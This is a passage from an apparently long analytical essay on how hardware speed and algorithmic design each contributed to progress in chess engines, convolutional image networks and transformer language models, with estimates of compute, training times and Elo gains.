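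Stockfish 8 still played at Kasparov's level of about 2850 points on 68 MIPS. A 1994 personal computer with a 100 MHz 486 processor could run at 70. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of Deep Blue's chess chips did for one position, which puts Deep Blue at about 8 million MIPS, more than 100,000 times what Stockfish used. This comparison overstates Stockfish's advantage, because a programmer writing for an ordinary computer would have chosen calculations that needed fewer instructions. Hippke estimated that better methods gave Stockfish a gain over other personal computer programs equal to about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

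This is a clear hardware overhang, since fast enough hardware existed long before the program. Its size is uncertain, partly because Kasparov earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating mostly against other programs. Hippke also kept memory constant, which may be unrealistic for very old machines, and allowed for an error of perhaps 20 percent in the speed estimates. The new program's advantage shrank on still slower machines. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 points on an old processor.

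The same curves have been used to estimate what it would have taken to win the 1995 world computer chess championship, which the program Fritz won. On one reading, modern algorithms would have won it with about 50 times less compute, and modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of much more than 1,000. By that measure hardware looks more important, but algorithms look far more important if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any machine.

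Hippke (2021) ran this second comparison in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, had a rating of 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. With about 200 times as much compute, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. Hippke estimated that the extra compute had raised its rating by 274 points, out of the 1,215 that had separated it from Stockfish 13. Over a shorter period, hardware and software contributed more equally. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good processor for under $1,000 became only about 8 times faster in those years, which was enough to close half the gap between the two versions.

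No single percentage describes how much of the progress came from hardware, because each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last, and an old program eventually gains very little from a faster machine. The calculation for 1995 also covers only the compute used during play, and Stockfish 8 needed a great deal more before its release.

### Fishtest and the two-point improvement

In early 2013 the programmer Gary Linscott set up Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that tests proposed changes to Stockfish. Costalba, in *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*, says the aim was to shorten the wait for each test and run more tests. A programmer submits a change, and the volunteers' machines play the new version against the old one. Fishtest measures each machine's speed and adjusts the time limits so that games on different machines are comparable.

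Most useful changes are small. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), making Stockfish 1 percent faster is worth about 2 Elo points in short games. A player with a lead of *d* points has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

which for 2 points is 0.5029, compared with 0.5 for equal players. Chance easily hides a difference of 0.0029. If 60 percent of games are draws and the others split evenly, a result differs from 0.5 by half a point in 40 percent of games. The variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the standard deviation is about 0.316. Over *n* games, the standard error of the average score is 0.316/√*n*. For 0.0029 to equal two standard errors,

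*n* = (2 × 0.316 / 0.0029)²

which comes to about 48,000 games when the difference isn't rounded. Even then, a genuine 2-point gain would pass this threshold only half the time. Catching it in five cases out of six would take about 109,000 games.

At two minutes a game, 48,000 games would take one processor core 67 days. *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, an online discussion, reports a count of 400 to 600 cores running Fishtest. With 500 cores, the same test takes a little over three hours, because the games can run at the same time. Someone with one computer could have tried five such changes in a year and would have had to judge most ideas by intuition.

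Fishtest also reduces the number of games needed to test a change. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, it checks the evidence as results arrive and stops once the answer is clear enough, so it usually rejects bad ideas after few games. It scores games in pairs to reduce the noise from openings that favor one side.

### How much faster Stockfish improved

Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* reports 159,600 games among 57 versions of Stockfish, all run on the same type of processor. The table below shows the improvement between versions from successive Februaries. Its last row comes from an updated list.

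| Period | Gain (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| February 2013 to February 2014 | 216 |
| February 2014 to February 2015 | 84 |
| February 2015 to February 2016 | 80 |
| February 2016 to February 2017 | 90 |

The hardware was constant, so these gains came from the program. They would be smaller against other opponents, because tests between versions of Stockfish exaggerate differences. Hippke found a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13 in such tests, but 379 on a rating list with many programs.

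Progress before Fishtest is harder to establish. Hair included two development versions, from December 2012 and January 2013, which were 32 and 19 points weaker than the previous official release. This suggests that programmers had been accepting harmful changes without noticing, but two versions are too few for a reliable baseline. Fishtest's first year may also have used up good ideas that nobody had been able to test before.

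Fishtest brought in people as well as processors. The 2013 announcement of Stockfish 3 lists several new contributors whose changes the project had accepted within weeks. A program could also improve quickly without a public network. One participant in the discussion of Hair's figures thought that Rybka, a commercial program of the 2000s, had made comparable progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best programs' ratings rose quite regularly between 1984 and 2018. The notable exception, a jump equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, five years before Fishtest.

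Still, the turnaround claim explains a good deal here. *Stockfish Progression* reports that Fishtest had used over 600 years of processor time on more than 15,000 tests, or about 15 days per test. A personal computer from 1995 ran Stockfish roughly 200 times slower than one core of a recent server, so the same tests would have taken more than 100,000 years of processor time on such machines. Programmers could have saved time by playing faster games, but they would have risked choosing changes that help only in fast games. Even so, a 1994 computer that could run a champion-level program was far too slow to develop one through this kind of testing.

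### AlphaZero and the small networks

The design changed in 2017 with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network scored positions and suggested which moves to examine. This let it beat Stockfish 8 while examining about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Training took about nine hours, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate the games. One such chip would have needed about five years, which would have made it impractical to develop the design by trial and error.

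Stockfish's programmers soon caught up by improving their own design. According to its January 2020 announcement, Stockfish 11 was 150 rating points stronger than the version that had lost. Programmers still wrote its scoring rules by hand.

That August they added a small neural network for scoring positions, a method first used in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from millions of positions that a moderately deep search had scored. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so an ordinary processor can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined half as many positions per second and still gained about 100 Elo points.

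Computer Chess Index (2026) has tested successive versions of Stockfish on one fixed processor. Version 12, which introduced the network, gained 168 points over version 11 in fast games and 105 in longer ones. Improvements over the previous three years had added 126 points in fast games and 104 in longer ones. By the release of Stockfish 14 in 2021, a graphics card could train a good network in a couple of hours. The finished network was small enough for ordinary processors, so people could probably have run one some years before anybody tried it in chess, which would be another hardware overhang.

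Training the network takes little compute partly because it uses results that other computers have already calculated. Stockfish 18, from January 2026, learned from over 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modeled on AlphaZero. Leela's networks need far more calculation for each position. A small network can therefore learn some of what a much larger one has learned, and a user needs very little compute to benefit. Kasparov noted in an editorial on AlphaZero that even a phone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

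### Sutton's lesson and McCarthy's complaint

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from the results of its own actions), used chess as the first example in his influential essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that can use more and more computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. According to Sutton, most chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they took it badly when deep search beat their methods.

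AlphaZero is good evidence for this view, and so is Stockfish. Its programmers deleted its hand-written scoring rules in August 2023, when, according to the Stockfish wiki, the rules were about 250 points weaker than the network. Deep Blue fits the view less well. Nielsen points out that it combined massive search with expert knowledge of chess, and Hsu's account of the changes after 1996 supports this. Hand-written rules also remained competitive for more than twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. Even now, people add chess knowledge to the learned system. In 2026, Stockfish 18 added network inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

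McCarthy objected to the same history for nearly the opposite reason. He wrote that chess was supposed to be the fruit fly of AI, a simple case that teaches general principles, but that researchers had replaced thought with computer power, like geneticists who spend their careers "breeding racing Drosophila". People consider only a few promising moves, reject a move because it resembles one that has already failed, and divide the board into parts that they analyze almost separately. Early programs tried the first two methods, but later ones largely dropped them. McCarthy argued that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, while existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

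McCarthy was right that a program could play at champion strength with far less computation than Deep Blue used, and Hippke's experiment is the best evidence for it. He was also right about selecting moves, since AlphaZero got much of its efficiency from a network that picks out promising ones. But he thought Go programs were weak because they couldn't divide a position into parts, which he called "absolutely necessary" in that game. AlphaZero mastered Go without being programmed to divide positions. Its network may have learned to do something similar, but researchers can't tell from its wins how the network works.

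McCarthy wanted to make computer chess scientific again, so he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical machines. Fishtest, the system for testing changes to Stockfish, comes close to this, with games at about that speed and time limits adjusted to each machine. It made programs much more efficient, as McCarthy had hoped. But a change gets into Stockfish by winning more games, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

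## Neural networks for images, 1989 to 2012

Chess programmers knew from the start what their programs should calculate, but nobody could list the thousand or so operations that Moravec thought vision required. A convolutional network learns operations of this kind from examples. The main parts of its design existed by 1989, but most researchers in computer vision ignored it until 2012.

### How a convolutional network works

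A computer stores a gray picture as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Yann Le Cun (later spelled LeCun), then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, Boser and colleagues, describes a network that reads digits from pictures of 16 by 16 points. The network applies small detectors to the picture, each covering a patch of 5 by 5 points. A detector has an adjustable number, called a weight, for each point in the patch. The network multiplies each point's brightness by its weight, adds up the results and one more adjustable number, and converts the total to a number within a fixed range. With suitable weights, the result is high when the patch contains, say, a slanting stroke.

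The network applies the same detector at 576 overlapping positions, which gives a map of where the stroke appears. All 576 positions share the same 26 numbers. If each had its own, this one map would need 14,976. Sharing makes sense because a stroke can turn up anywhere in the picture, and a network with fewer adjustable numbers is less likely to memorize its training examples. The next layer averages each block of 2 by 2 results, so the stroke's exact position matters less. Another layer detects combinations of strokes and is followed by another averaging step, and then ten output units give a score for each digit.

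Nobody tells the detectors what to look for. The weights start at random values, and the network scores a training picture. The target is +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the other nine, and the error *E* measures how far the scores are from these targets. A method called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus, to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. Each weight *w* moves a little in the direction that reduces it:

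*w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps, the detectors respond to patterns that help to tell digits apart.

Both halves of this design had predecessors. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, from around 1980, arranged its layers similarly but learned without labels, and Paul Werbos had described a form of backpropagation in 1974. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) argues that slow machines helped delay the adoption of backpropagation until the late 1980s. Earlier neural networks used units that were either on or off, so the computer could add up their signals without multiplying, which was very slow at the time. Backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly. According to LeCun, these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions per second. LeCun took part in this work and does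 not test his explanation, but it fits the period, when the typical AI researcher had about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second).

### Three days for one test

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the first version of the digit reader. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 handwritten digits. Training took 23 passes through those digits, which ran for three days on a Sun workstation. The trained network misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, about 5 percent.

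The version described by Le Cun and colleagues also took about three days to train. It had only 2,578 independent weights, because the team had removed weights from a network with four times as many. It misread about 4.6 percent of the handwritten digits. Rejecting the most doubtful 9 percent reduced the error on the rest to 1 percent. The team chose the rejection thresholds using the test digits, so a post office would probably have had slightly worse results.

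The finished network classified more than 30 digits per second on a signal-processing chip in a personal computer. Only the search for a design was slow. A researcher with one workstation who waited for each result before training the next network could train about 120 networks a year.

### The same network in 90 seconds

In 2022 an AI researcher rebuilt the 1989 network with modern software, using similar digits from a later collection because the original ones had apparently been lost. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. At that speed, tests that would have taken a year in 1989 would take three hours. The researcher then added later ideas one after another.

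| Version | Passes through the training digits | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 23 | 102 |
| Reconstruction | 23 | 82 |
| Plus a newer measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| Plus a newer rule for adjusting weights | 23 | 72 |
| Plus slightly shifted copies of the digits | 60 | 43 |
| Plus dropout and ReLU | 80 | 32 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. ReLU is a simpler way of calculating a unit's output. Small differences in the table mean little, since chance could easily shift a count of 80 by nine or so. But the changes in the last two rows, which both needed longer training, accounted for 40 of the 50 mistakes that the newer ideas removed. The two changes that needed no extra passes accounted for the other ten. Training the best version in 1989 would have taken almost 12 days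 instead of three.

More data helped too. With about seven times as many training digits, the reconstruction made 54 mistakes without the newer ideas and 24 with them. The researcher concluded that anyone taking this knowledge back to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the network further.

### A working product, but no bigger machines

LeCun reports that by the late 1990s, a system built around convolutional networks was reading between 10 and 20 percent of all bank checks in the United States. This should have been an ideal case for the design claim, because the method had shown promise on a small machine and then worked in a commercial product. Money for much bigger machines should have followed.

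Bell Laboratories built a series of special chips, one of which ran a digit-reading network about 500 times faster than the best workstations. But the engineers eventually dropped them in favor of software on ordinary signal processors, and within two years a general type of reprogrammable chip was just as fast. Elsewhere, researchers had lost interest in neural networks by the mid-1990s. LeCun attributes this to slow computers, a lack of large collections of labeled examples for most tasks, and the need for researchers to write their own software, which institutions were often reluctant to share. A typical workstation could do about 10 million FLOP/s, and training even a simple network to read characters could take weeks.

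Researchers also doubted that the method would work on anything harder. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) described this doubt in a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, their paper about the 2012 network. They recalled that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most people in the field thought that a vision system needed careful design by hand. Networks that read digits had not persuaded them that a network could learn to recognize objects in photographs. Loosemore raised the same objection when Porter praised Hinton's networks in 2008.

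As late as 2009, it was largely an open question whether convolutional networks could sort detailed photographs into categories. Few people could have tested this, because training a large network on ordinary processors would have taken weeks.

### Graphics cards

Graphics chips, made for video games, do the same simple calculation for many points on a screen at once, which also makes them suitable for the multiplications in a neural network. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, tested this on deep belief networks, the layered networks that Legg had suggested might imitate the cortex. Training ran 12 to 72 times faster on a card with 240 small processors than on an ordinary processor with two cores, and the largest networks sped up the most. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

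The gain required new programs. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but the card spent only 0.5 percent of that time calculating and the rest moving numbers in and out of its memory. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the whole network on the card and sent it training examples in large batches. Moravec's program on the Connection Machine had run into a similar problem.

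Slow machines had also limited the networks people tried. The published deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues looked up had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. They worried that results at this size could be misleading, and cited sparse coding, another learning method, as an example. Units in large sparse coding models developed a selective response also found in the brain, which small models didn't show. A researcher with a slow computer could therefore have tested the right idea and seen nothing of interest.

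In the years after 2006, many researchers believed that a network with many layers needed "pre-training", in which it learned one layer at a time from unlabeled data, before ordinary training could succeed. Pre-training had revived interest in neural networks. Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, found that convolutional networks did not need it if they had enough labeled examples and a fast graphics card. They put the speed gain from the card at 50 to 100 times, on top of a 60,000-fold improvement in ordinary computers since the early 1990s.

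### The 2012 network

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million photographs, sorted into about 22,000 categories by people recruited online. From 2010, an annual competition used 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. Programs gave five labels for each photograph, and the main measure counted an error if none was right.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that one network took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 gaming graphics cards. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection, while a single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent. The runner-up also averaged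 several programs, so the comparison between the two entries is fair, but a single network beat the runner-up by about 8 percentage points, not 11.

| | Digit reader, 1989 | ImageNet network, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 7,291 | 1.2 million | about 160 |
| Numbers per picture | 256 | 150,528 | about 590 |
| Weights | 9,760 | 60 million | about 6,100 |
| Passes through the data | 23 | about 90 | about 4 |
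| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | about 2 |

Training a network took slightly longer in 2012 than in 1989, even though computers were vastly faster, because researchers had used the extra speed to train bigger networks on more data. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the size of their network was limited by the memory on their graphics cards and the training time they were willing to tolerate. They kept some tests short by trying ideas first on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, but they also removed layers from the full network to see what each contributed.

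Nobody could have trained this network in the 1990s. LeCun puts workstations then at about 10 million FLOP/s and graphics cards in the early 2010s at around a trillion. At those speeds, two cards match 200,000 workstations, so their five days of training would have taken one workstation over 2,700 years. Even if the cards ran at only a tenth of their nominal speed, it would have taken more than 270 years.

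Much of the design was old. The table below shows how much each part changed the error rate, using the competition's five-label measure unless otherwise noted.

| Part of the design | Where it came from | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of shared detectors, trained by backpropagation | 1980s | Removing one middle layer made the network's first guess wrong about 2 points more often |
| ReLU | Recent, from a 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton | Training six times faster in a test on tiny pictures |
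| Dropout | A few months old | Prevented much memorizing, but doubled the training needed |
| Scaling each unit's output by its neighbors' | New version of an older idea | 1.2 points |
| Combining results from overlapping blocks | A small change to an old step | 0.3 points |
| Splitting the network between two cards | New, similar to work by Cireşan and colleagues | 1.2 points, compared with a smaller network on one card |

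The three measured improvements in the last rows add up to less than 3 points, and one of them was mainly a way to fit a larger network. Most of the 8-point lead over the runner-up must have come from the old design, trained at a size that nobody had tried on these photographs. The network had 1,376 detectors in five layers, which happens to be close to the thousand operations that Moravec guessed in 1976. The first layer learned to respond to edges and patches of color, as Moravec's examples from physiology would suggest. The result also answers McCarthy's objection that nobody knew the brute-force solution to vision, because a machine could learn something like it from 1.2 million labeled examples without anyone writing it down.

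Much of the success was due to those labels. In their 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient" and thank Fei-Fei Li's team for the huge effort of building it. Without enough pictures, a network with 60 million weights memorizes the ones it has. Even with 1.2 million, the team had to train on shifted and mirrored copies to prevent memorization. The prologue to the same reprint says that deep networks had also needed "hugely more computation." The other competitors had the same photographs, but their best program still had an error rate of 26.2 percent.

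By 2012 any serious laboratory could get the data and buy the same cards as the Toronto team, which differed in believing in the design and being able to program the cards well. So there was a hardware overhang, though a short one. Raina and colleagues had trained a network with 100 million weights on a single card in 2009, and the competition's photographs had been available since 2010. A shortage of people willing to try seems a better explanation than a shortage of compute for the last two years or so of the delay, but it can't account for the twenty years before that.

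### What trial and error found in ReLU

Older networks usually calculated a unit's output with a smooth S-shaped curve such as tanh(*x*), which levels off at −1 and 1. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, uses

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

which passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The difference matters because backpropagation multiplies by the slope of this function at each layer. At *x* = 3, the slope of tanh is only about 0.01, so the signal that tells earlier layers how to change almost disappears. For any positive *x*, the slope of a ReLU is 1.

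*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a blog post on hardware and the arrival of general AI, uses ReLU as evidence that faster turnaround on experiments helps researchers find better designs. Backpropagation relies on slopes, and a ReLU's graph has a corner at zero, where the slope is undefined. The post argues that theories requiring smooth functions delayed the discovery of ReLU's benefits, and that it is still a bit hard to explain why ReLU works better. If so, people found it by testing many things, which faster machines make easier.

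The post somewhat overstates the mystery, since the slope of tanh explains fairly well why ReLU trains faster. But people may have taken that explanation seriously only after they saw the results. The 2022 reconstruction of the digit reader supports the post in a different way, because replacing tanh with ReLU in the original network made no substantial difference to its accuracy. A researcher who tried ReLU in 1989 would have waited three days, seen no real gain and probably moved on. ReLU mattered a great deal on the larger networks of 2012. At a sixth of the speed, five or six days of training would have become a month or more, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say they couldn't have experimented with such large networks using the older units. They measured the sixfold gain on one small network, though, and note that it varies with the design.

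The blog post quotes Hinton's short list of what held neural networks back: the labeled collections were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong kind of unit. The post counts slow computers as clear evidence that progress depended on hardware, the wrong unit as weak evidence for the same view, and the starting weights as mild evidence against it, because better theory seems to have solved that problem. This division is reasonable, but the categories overlap. Researchers had wrongly concluded that deep networks couldn't learn from random starting weights, and the mistake was hard to correct while each attempt took weeks. Krizhevsky and colleagues skipped pre-training on unlabeled pictures only to keep their experiments simple, and still expected that it would help.

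### The unused speed-ups

By 2018 ImageNet had become evidence for the opposite view. A Stanford contest, DAWNBench, asked teams to train a network on ImageNet to a fixed accuracy as quickly and cheaply as possible. The first entry took 10 days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, one entry took 18 minutes and cost $35, and another took 30 minutes and cost $14. Much of the speedup came from using more and newer chips. But even on one unchanged machine with eight graphics chips, the time fell from 15 hours to 3, mostly through methods that researchers already knew but hadn't combined. One was to start with small versions of the pictures and enlarge them during training.

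People who think AI is short of ideas concluded that computing power was not what held researchers back, because researchers would otherwise have adopted a free fivefold speed-up at once. Many researchers also chose training settings by trying every combination on a grid, although more efficient methods existed, which again suggests that compute was less scarce than their own time.

There were several good replies:

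- By 2018 ImageNet was a small problem. It took about 10,000 times less compute than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, so plenty of compute for one says little about the other.
- Part of the fivefold gain came from switching to less precise numbers, which the newer chips could process much faster. On one of Google's own chips, which had used such numbers from the start, software still cut the time from 12.5 hours to under 3.
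- Buying compute can be cheaper than saving it. One participant could have spent perhaps six months squeezing a program into 32 gigabytes of memory, and instead spent a few thousand dollars on a machine with 128.
- If most academics believe that progress needs new ideas, they won't work hard to speed up training, whether or not the belief is correct.

Another participant thought the two sides disagreed mainly about how predictable experiments are. The hard part is coming up with a promising idea if such ideas usually work, but testing enough of them if they usually fail. The history of ReLU and pre-training suggests that researchers often predicted poorly which ideas would work for image networks.

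The same reasoning about unused speed-ups leads to the opposite conclusion for 2012. Krizhevsky wrote highly efficient code for the cards, and the team split its network across two of them because one had too little memory. The ordinary processor prepared altered pictures while the cards were busy, so this step added no time. The team probably wouldn't have gone to so much trouble if computing power had been plentiful. It also wrote that all its experiments suggested that the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

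### How quickly the machines came

Companies had begun to invest before the competition. According to LeCun, by 2009 groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM were using deep networks to make far fewer errors in speech recognition, and within 18 months such systems were running on Android phones. Google then ran a much larger experiment, described in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012). Google trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million pictures from the internet for three days, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Without any labels, the network developed a unit that detected faces.

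Google's cluster produced an impressive result, but a network trained on two gaming cards in Toronto had more influence on the field later that year. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes the two approaches as "scaling out" to many machines and "scaling up" with graphics chips. Google's cluster shows that a large company was willing to supply machines after a partial success in a related field, and that the most successful design doesn't necessarily get the biggest machine.

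Krizhevsky and colleagues write that, after the competition, the computer vision community switched to deep networks "over the next year or two". Google bought the three researchers' small company in 2013 and was running its own chips for neural networks in its data centers by 2015. By then, better hardware, deeper networks and other technical advances had cut the error rate by another factor of three. In 2019 LeCun, by then at Facebook, reported that its users uploaded 2 to 3 billion photographs a day, and that each went through several convolutional networks within two seconds.

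Bigger machines followed the success of 2012 within about three years, as the design claim predicts, but took more than twenty years to follow the success of 1989. Two differences were that the 2012 result came on a hard public test where rival methods had failed to keep up, and that anyone could repeat it. The Toronto team released its code, and the graphics cards were sold in shops. LeCun thinks a method needs good results to spread, but also suitable hardware and easy-to-use software.

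### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades, then succeeded thanks to a chip designed for games. LeCun had made a similar point a year earlier, writing that researchers' tools "fashion our thoughts more than we care to admit".

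Hardware also influences the details of how networks are trained. Researchers usually train on batches of examples because this makes better use of a graphics chip, although LeCun sees no algorithmic reason for it. The 1989 digit reader learned from one digit at a time. When the researcher who rebuilt it tried this on a powerful data-center chip, training was slower than on the laptop. Someone who owned only that chip might have rejected the method as too slow without learning how well it reads digits.

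The success of convolutional networks is therefore strong evidence that they work, but much weaker evidence that other designs don't. Porter's network of linked concepts would have run badly on the same cards because it had to fetch data from all over a computer's memory. Building special hardware for such a design is risky. LeCun recalls that some neural network chips failed because they were too inflexible, and others because they were made for kinds of network with no proven use. It is therefore hard to get hardware built for an unproven design, and without that hardware the design may never be shown to work.

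Supporters of any bad design can also use this argument and blame the hardware for its failure. But convolutional networks had already read handwritten digits well on a slow workstation in 1989, using a small version of the method that later worked on photographs. A neglected design that can do something comparable at a small size deserves a large test much more than one that has never worked at any size.

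## Language models: small trials, then very large machines

After 2012 deep networks spread from images to language, and in 2017 a group at Google developed the transformer, training its models on one machine with eight graphics chips. Three years later OpenAI trained a model that would have taken that machine about 130 years to train. The largest technology companies now borrow hundreds of billions of dollars a year for AI. The design claim depends on success coming before the money.

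### How a transformer works

Before 2017 most translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. The network can't start on the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle. Anything the network needs from the first word also has to remain in the summary through 49 updates.

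Researchers already had a partial remedy called attention, which connects any two words directly, but they nearly always added it to a recurrent network. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. Their network turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of 512 numbers, and from each list it calculates shorter lists called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network multiplies its query by the key of every token in the passage, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become 88 and 12 percent. The token's result is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. In "The dog chased the cat until it got tired", a trained network might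 give "dog" a large share when it updates "it".

For a whole passage at once, the calculation is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row per token and *d* is the length of each key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √*d* because long keys tend to produce large scores. They suspected that softmax then levels off and its slope almost disappears, which is the same trouble that tanh caused in image networks.

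Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables, which graphics chips do well, and the rows can be computed at the same time. By the paper's rough count, a recurrent layer processes a sentence of 50 tokens in 50 sequential steps, with about 13 million operations. An attention layer uses about 1.3 million operations for the same sentence, and its number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the sentence's length. It no longer uses fewer operations once a passage has more tokens than the 512 numbers in each list. During training, the network can also predict every word of a passage at the same time, because the correct text is already known and the program hides the later words from each prediction. The finished model still has to write new text one token at a time.

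The chips also influenced the details. Vaswani and colleagues scored queries against keys by multiplying them, because existing programs for multiplying tables of numbers made this much faster in practice than another known method. In theory, the two methods need about the same amount of calculation.

### Half a day on eight chips

The base model trained in 12 hours and the large one in three and a half days. On a standard English-to-German test, the large model scored more than 2 points above the best earlier result, which came from several networks combined. On English-to-French, it slightly beat a combination of networks that took about 50 times as much compute to train. This fits the design claim very well, because a machine that many laboratories could afford was enough to show the method's value.

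A good laboratory probably had enough compute for one training run of this kind up to five years before the design appeared in 2017. The base model took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At a trillion FLOP/s each, the two gaming cards used for the 2012 ImageNet result would have needed 19 days, and eight such cards about five. Small memories and slow connections between the cards would have made the run harder.

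The search took much more than one run. According to a note in the paper, one author tested "countless model variants", and two others replaced the group's software, which greatly sped up the research. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) explored the settings for English-to-Czech translation without changing the design. Its experiments used about four years of graphics-chip time, or six months on eight chips. It recommends using all the chips for one experiment at a time rather than running several small experiments side by side.

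Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had worked on the 2012 image network, gave similar advice in June 2017, the month the transformer paper appeared. He told Elon Musk, then one of OpenAI's main funders, that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that running many at once was much less useful. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Sutskever thought academic laboratories had kept up with Google because a large cluster used to help only with running more experiments. By 2017 engineers could combine hundreds of chips to run one experiment 100 times larger in about the same time.

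A month later Sutskever wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He explained that researchers lose track of what they were thinking during longer runs, and choose a bigger model when runs are shorter. The 95 percent figure is an impression, and the range is a little high, since the digit reader of 1989, the image network of 2012 and the transformer all trained in under a week. But the machines they trained on differed enormously in speed, which supports his explanation that human patience determines how long a test runs and hardware determines how large a model researchers can test in that time.

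### From one machine to GPT-3

OpenAI then made transformers much bigger with little change to the design. Its language models grew from about 100 million weights in 2018 to 1.5 billion with GPT-2 in 2019 and 175 billion with GPT-3 in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3's training as a fairly straightforward enlargement of the method used for GPT-2. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Google's PaLM used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

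| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on the 2017 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 2017 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 12 hours |
| Transformer, large | 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 days |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | about 130 years |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | about 1,000 years |

GPT-3 was itself an experiment to find out whether a larger model would be better at doing a task after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. GPT-2 could sometimes do this, but badly, and it answered only 4 percent of the questions in one test of general knowledge. Prediction of text had improved steadily with size, so Brown and colleagues guessed that this ability would too. On TriviaQA, another test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64 percent of questions without examples and 71 percent with them, which matched or beat systems trained specially for the task. It still did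 poorly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Together they used about 14 percent as much compute as the full-size model. The benefit of including examples in the prompt often grew with model size, so someone who could train only the smallest version would have seen little reason to pursue the idea.

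### Predicting a large model from small ones

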